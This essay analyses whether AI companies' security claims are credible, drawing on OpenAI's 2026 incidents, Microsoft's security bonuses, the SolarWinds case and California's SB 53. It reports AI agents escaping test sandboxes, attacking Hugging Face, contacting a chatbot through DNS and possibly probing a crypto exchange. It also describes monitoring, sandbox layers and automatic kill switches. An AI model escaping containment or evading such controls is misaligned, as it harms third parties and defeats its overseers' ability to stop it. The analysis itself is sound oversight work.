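OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also cited an unreleased model, Astra, which it had judged a critical cybersecurity risk. That judgment probably mattered, but the company's own post describes restrictions that began immediately after the incident and requirements it defined over the following weeks, so the incident clearly influenced the safeguards strongly.

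### The warnings about testing

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints the opening of the Times article, describes emails the Times had seen. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

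Reporters who look for warnings after an accident will usually find some, because in a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have complained about almost everything that later goes wrong, and about many things that don't. The existence of the two emails would therefore be weak evidence on its own.

The emails are stronger evidence than that for two reasons. First, in its August post, OpenAI confirmed the substance of the complaint by acknowledging that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It explained that it had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous, which is a sensible use of limited resources if the ranking is right. Second, the executives replied to the employees that there was a schedule. They apparently did not claim that the monitoring was adequate or that the employees had misunderstood it.

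凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, cites employees who said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its CISO, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. If so, Stuckey had a powerful colleague involved in security, but one with many other responsibilities. How well the arrangement worked would depend on how often Brockman put the schedule ahead of Stuckey's advice.

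The Times also spoke to independent security researchers who had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes one such team, from the startup Hacktron, which reached OpenAI's internal code repository in less than 72 hours and stopped before reading the source code. The researchers told the Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports.

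OpenAI disputed the general account. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once on flaws that outsiders report. Pusateri added that OpenAI recognized it had to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development. Dated messages between OpenAI and the researchers could confirm or refute the claim that it acts at once. The claim about internal channels does not address the employees' complaint, since they had reached the top executives without difficulty but failed to change anything.

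### Older complaints and a larger effort

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story that AsiaOne carried in November, reports that employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

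Their main example was OpenAI's code, most of which was kept in one large repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones outside their own work. The repository's size may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights or critical details of its models.

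Both descriptions can be accurate, but they show how narrow the 2024 claim of least privilege was. It covered access to the research systems but not what an employee could learn from reading the code. For a foreign laboratory that can afford its own computers, the code might be worth nearly as much as the weights, and it goes out of date more slowly.

Reuters also obtained the closest thing to a staffing figure in any account of OpenAI's security. One anonymous source said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. The claim rests on this one source, and the total number of production engineers is unknown. The move would have taken substantial effort away from building and running products, and it also suggests that much security work remained to be done. OpenAI officially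 replied that it "invests heavily" in security, but the figure that would have supported this came from a leak.

Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned that April, attributed the earlier shortfall to competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This fits the executives' reply about the release schedule. It would also apply to OpenAI's competitors, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's security was worse than theirs.

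### The dismissed researchers' letter

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

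A week later Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said that talking to outsiders had been part of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the research organization OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said that board members and senior executives knew about it. Wang had been given access to an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang had reported it within minutes.

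They asked OpenAI to keep its recent promise to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to let safety staff speak openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on these contacts because the old rules were changing during the investigation.

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

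The dismissals are hard to interpret as evidence because strict security and retaliation can look the same from outside. A company that is serious about protecting secrets will sometimes fire people who share them without permission, and may be especially strict after a bad summer, but a company can also use the same rules to remove critics. Aschenbrenner's case had the same difficulty. In both cases, OpenAI said employees had mishandled information, and the employees said they had shared it in good faith with people who could help.

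One way to tell the difference is to see how much access OpenAI gives outside evaluators. If METR gets the access that Altman promised on September 12, the dismissals will look more like an attempt to enforce rules. If OpenAI narrows that access, the main fear expressed in the letter will have been justified. The SSC could find out sooner because it can ask for the evidence that OpenAI has withheld from the public.

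### A hidden recorder and a break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. He has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

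When Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public documents from 2024, they found no OpenAI program for detecting insider threats. Two years later, the company evidently had some ability to detect them, because it found the device. OpenAI described its recent actions as its security program "doing its job", which is reasonable in this case, though nobody knows how many other devices it may have missed.

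The same month, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

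In the cases where people, rather than models, got in or tried to listen, nobody reached model weights. This is to be expected if both companies protect their weights much better than their office systems, as they say they do. But the cases support that claim only a little, because Hacktron stopped voluntarily and the 2023 hacker may never have looked for weights.

On November 2, OpenAI announced a security "sprint" in which Cathedral's researchers would work with OpenAI's teams and models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). The Reuters story about years of staff warnings came out the next day. Reuters had asked OpenAI for comment, so the company probably knew the story was coming and may have chosen the date accordingly. Still, inviting in people who have just embarrassed a competitor is a risk, especially for a company with a lot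 to hide, at least if Cathedral is free to publish what it finds.

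## Statements that cost the company something: paused training, executive pay and legal liability

OpenAI's security posts of 2024 required little beyond the staff time to write them. In a post on August 18, 2026, about a month after it discovered the Hugging Face break-in, the company reported larger sacrifices. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training favors the attempts that score well. OpenAI also had to pay for new monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitored.

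### What the pause cost

According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety. Outside experts told the magazine that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. A company that spends, say, $20 billion a year on computing spends that much in about two to seven hours.

The cost of the pause is harder to estimate because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20, when the company shut down a service its training depended on and restored it with more restrictions. On August 7, OpenAI confined the unreleased model Astra to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might be a critical cybersecurity risk. In the following week, the computing allotted to Astra-class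 models fell by 59.2 percent. The amount allotted to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in these workloads, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The August 7 restrictions therefore left few chips idle and mainly delayed OpenAI's work on its most advanced model. The 85 percent figure is more believable than the phrase "great cost" in the August post, because OpenAI published it voluntarily even though it makes the company's sacrifice look smaller.

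The 20 percent monitoring figure is a share of an undisclosed total. Monitoring would add $200 million a year if the monitored inference costs $1 billion, and $1.6 billion if it costs $8 billion. The figure is compatible with Mark Chen's later statement that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety work. If all of that went to monitoring, it could cover inference that uses 25 to 50 percent of the company's computing power, but both numbers come from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing.

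### Would a careless company have paused too?

The sacrifices in the August post belong to different cost mechanisms.

| What OpenAI reported | Mechanism | Why it might still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week pause, already over | Sunk cost | Almost any company might pause after such an incident |
| Monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference watched | Installment cost | OpenAI can reduce the monitoring later without telling anyone |
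| Rebuilt research systems | Reducible cost | OpenAI needs them anyway to train its next models |
| Restrictions on Astra under an existing policy | Tying hands | OpenAI decides when the policy applies and can rewrite it |

A company with weak security should lose more from a pause, because it has more to repair before it can restart. But the incident gave companies a strong reason to pause whether their security was strong or weak. Suppose 90 percent of companies with strong security and 75 percent of those with weak security would pause after their models had attacked another business. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and an outsider who put the chance that the company has strong security at 50 percent should raise it to about 55 percent. If 20 percent of strong companies and 4 percent of weak ones would pause for the same repairs without an incident, the ratio would be 5 and the estimate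 would rise to 83 percent.

The restrictions on Astra look more like a kept promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". To its credit, OpenAI applied the restrictions when it could have called the early evidence inconclusive and continued as before. But the policy binds OpenAI only weakly, because its leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group and the company can revise the policy by itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was about to revise its rules. OpenAI said the new approach would extend beyond the old policy.

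The announcement also advertised a powerful model. In *Path to Astra* on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and explained that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and exploit them without a human directing each step. A defense agency or a security firm could read that warning as a product description. The publicity would offset part of a company's loss from the restrictions, whether or not it was careful about security.

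Still, the August post is much better evidence than a general statement that OpenAI takes security seriously. Researchers whose training runs stopped knew whether the pause happened and roughly how long it lasted. The company's finance staff could contradict a badly inflated monitoring figure. Anthropic, by contrast, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. That could mean its controls were better or that it set a lower standard, and Anthropic gave up nothing by making the statement.

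### A second pause and a 35-second switch

On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August improvements had not been enough.

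The safeguards had not been enough to contain the agent, but the monitoring worked. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a person began reviewing the behavior three minutes after the system flagged it, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. The second pause lasted until October 1.

That sequence seems to conflict with OpenAI's August rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI may not have given this alert top priority, or it may have missed its own target. Outsiders can ask which happened only because OpenAI had published the 30-minute limit.

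The second pause is somewhat better evidence of caution than the first. The agent had questioned a chatbot, which is far less serious than breaking into another company, and managers who cared only about the release schedule might have fixed the fault without pausing. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then. That week, the research firm Transluce had also reported that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

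OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company now handles a model from training to release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models inside three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out.

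The most important change is that the system can stop work without waiting for staff to decide. In June, staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and in September they took more than two hours to end the work. Under the November rules, 日本時事新聞 reports, the system stops the work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central service called Control Room can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. If Control Room fails, output from advanced research models stops.

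Automatic stopping is a promising signal because it costs a company more if its systems are less secure. If each stop wastes $500,000 of computing and staff time, a company whose models reach the internet once a year loses $500,000, while one whose models do so 40 times loses $20 million and will be tempted to switch automatic stopping off. Outsiders could use it as evidence only if they knew it had stayed on, for example from an auditor who reads the logs.

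The new figures reported from the November post are times, not costs, though OpenAI has published costs elsewhere. In September it reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of coding agents a day at list prices. Citing another post on the same subject from November 18, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day. Publishing an annual total for security spending would help an attacker only slightly more than these figures help a competitor.

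### Microsoft puts security into executive pay

On June 13, 2024, the day OpenAI announced Paul Nakasone's appointment, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to a US House committee about his company's security failures. Hackers linked to China had broken into Microsoft's email service the year before and read senior US officials' messages. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, called the intrusion preventable and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticized the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the break-in uncorrected for months.

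Microsoft had announced in May that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Smith told the committee that, from July 2024, the board would base one third of the individual performance element of each leader's annual bonus on cybersecurity. This is a form of tying hands, since the leaders lose money if they neglect the promise.

The amount of pay tied to security depends on the rest of the bonus formula. Suppose an executive earns $20 million, including a $4 million target bonus, and individual performance determines 30 percent of the bonus. If security counts for a third of that portion, it determines $400,000, or 2 percent of total pay. If shipping a product three months early would raise the value of the executive's shares by $1 million, the executive would gain more from shipping early than from earning the full security portion. The board judges whether the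 executive has earned that portion, and it relies partly on management's reports.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the company's security failures. The board cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million, according to Microsoft's proxy statement. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The reduction was real and anyone could check it, but it equaled only about 7 percent of what he received.

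Microsoft also gave a staffing figure, which OpenAI has never done. In a September 2024 progress report, it said it had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security program, or about 15 percent of the 228,000 people it employed that June. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the effort is worth $6.8 billion annually. Outsiders can't reproduce the number because "equivalent" covers people who spend part of their time on security, and Microsoft did not explain how it counted them. Some of these engineers would have fixed flaws in their own products anyway. The figure is evidence that Microsoft redirected a very large amount of work to security, but it does not measure the size of a security department.

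Later reports were mixed. Microsoft has reported progress on removing unused accounts and protecting the keys that sign users in, work directly relevant to the 2023 failure. But in July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully fixed. The same month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, under American supervisors who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft said it ended the practice. Much of the affected software and the staffing arrangement predated the new bonuses, so these cases don't prove that linking pay to security failed. They do show that a company can assign thousands of engineers to security and still miss a risk that seems obvious in hindsight.

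### The statement on SolarWinds' website

A false security claim becomes expensive if someone can sue over it. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold software for managing networks. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, which reached thousands of customers before the code was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

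Part of the SEC's case against SolarWinds concerned a "Security Statement" on its website, a page much like the ones AI companies publish. The statement described strong password rules and limits on who could access the company's systems. The SEC alleged that employees knew both were poor, and quoted internal messages and presentations.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. The statement was written for customers, but investors could read it too. He rejected the claims based on the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, meaning statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also found the company's formal risk warnings adequate.

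The judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had committed fraud. The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025, before any trial, and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds had separately agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a shareholders' lawsuit.

The law behind the case also covers sales of shares in private companies, so it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic before either planned a listing. Under Engelmayer's distinction, OpenAI's June 2024 statement that access to stored weights "requires multi-party approval" is specific enough to create legal risk if it was false, but its statement that it "invests heavily" in security probably isn't.

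### Why liability makes companies vague

Legal liability turns cheap talk into a costly signal because a company that makes a false statement faces an expected penalty, much as it would if it broke a contract with a penalty clause.

Suppose a specific claim about access to model weights brings in $10 million of business, and losing a lawsuit over it costs $100 million. A company with weak security has a 20 percent chance of losing such a lawsuit, so its expected loss is $20 million and it doesn't publish the claim. A company with strong security has a 2 percent chance, because even careful companies make mistakes. Its expected loss is $2 million, so it publishes the claim and expects to gain $8 million. Publishing the claim is therefore evidence of strong security, even though the claim takes only a minute to write.

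Both companies can also publish a vague claim, such as a commitment to "industry-leading" protection. Suppose this claim brings in $4 million and carries a 1 percent risk for the weak company and almost none for the strong one. The weak company expects to make $3 million after accounting for the risk, so it publishes the vague claim. The strong company prefers the specific claim if it is confident that claim is true.

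Many companies can't be that confident. OpenAI's research systems changed several times a day in 2024, and its controls had exceptions. If a well-protected company thinks there is an 8 percent chance that a forgotten exception will make its specific claim false, its expected loss is $8 million, which leaves only $2 million of the gain. A vague claim is then worth twice as much as the specific one. Liability therefore makes specific claims more believable but rarer, and it can push honest companies into the same vague wording as careless ones.

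Vague wording can still expose a company to fines. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading disclosures after the same Russian campaign had affected them all. One of them, Unisys, paid $4 million after describing its cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew it had suffered intrusions.

### California's rule on false statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights.

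SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, which raises the chance that somebody will expose a lie.

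A $1 million fine is too small to deter a company from making a false statement worth $10 million, even if it is certain to be caught. Fines for several violations could add up, and the embarrassment of a state lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine. But for companies whose shares sell for tens of billions of dollars, the law's main effect is probably to make them write down their practices.

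OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and European rules. The company keeps a separate *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can therefore promise more in the voluntary document without automatically creating a legal duty to keep the promise. A false statement about managing catastrophic risk would still be illegal wherever OpenAI made it.

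SB 53 lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This compromise is useful because outsiders learn that a detail exists and officials may be able to check it later.

### What a prospectus puts at risk

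The heaviest liability comes with a public share offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, includes a material falsehood or a misleading omission. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated reasonably.

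Anthropic's offering was worth roughly $79 billion. If a false statement about security came to light and the shares fell 10 percent because of it, buyers could claim up to about $7.9 billion, nearly 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The company could reduce the sum by proving that something else caused part of the fall. An outright lie about its defenses would still be reckless, so a specific statement in a prospectus is far better evidence than the same words in a blog post.

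This liability also gives directors a personal reason to check the company's security claims. If OpenAI lists its shares while Nakasone is a director, investors will be able to sue him, among others, over its registration statement. Insurance usually covers directors against such suits, but as a former NSA chief, he would find it hard to argue that he was not equipped to question a claim about security.

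Securities law makes companies say less before an offering. When Anthropic announced its draft filing in June 2026, it cited Rule 135, which allows a company to give little more than the basic facts of a planned offering. It hadn't yet set the number of shares or the price. The company had nothing to gain from describing how well it protects Claude.

The warning of existential risk that Nolan reported from Anthropic's October filing is more alarming than anything in an ordinary security post, but it is less of a sacrifice than it seems, because a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs. Companies with strong and weak security both have this reason to warn, so a general warning that hackers might steal valuable technology would barely distinguish them. Investors would learn more from a dated statement about a control already in place. The SEC requires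 companies to describe their cybersecurity management in annual reports, so Anthropic's first annual report will be the next place to look for such a statement.

### An accord that nobody can enforce

In September 2026, a US accord on AI self-regulation called for audits and board oversight but included no means of enforcement. A company that endorses it makes a promise without tying its hands, in Fearon's sense. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety and security, so board oversight might require almost nothing new from it. Audits could demand more, especially if the auditors choose what to examine and publish what they find. If the company chooses the scope and keeps the results private, a company with weak security can accept an audit as easily as one with strong security.

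Past voluntary commitments give little reason for confidence. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked the public documents of companies that had promised the White House to protect their model weights, and most scored zero on that promise. A federal arrangement for vetting models before release is even harder to judge. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would show the details only to companies that might take part, so nobody else could tell whether a participant had met the terms.

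The September accord could still matter if companies make claims about following it. A company breaks no law by skipping an audit, but if it tells investors that it passed one, or tells the public that an audit confirmed its management of catastrophic risk, the SEC or California's attorney general can ask to see the report.
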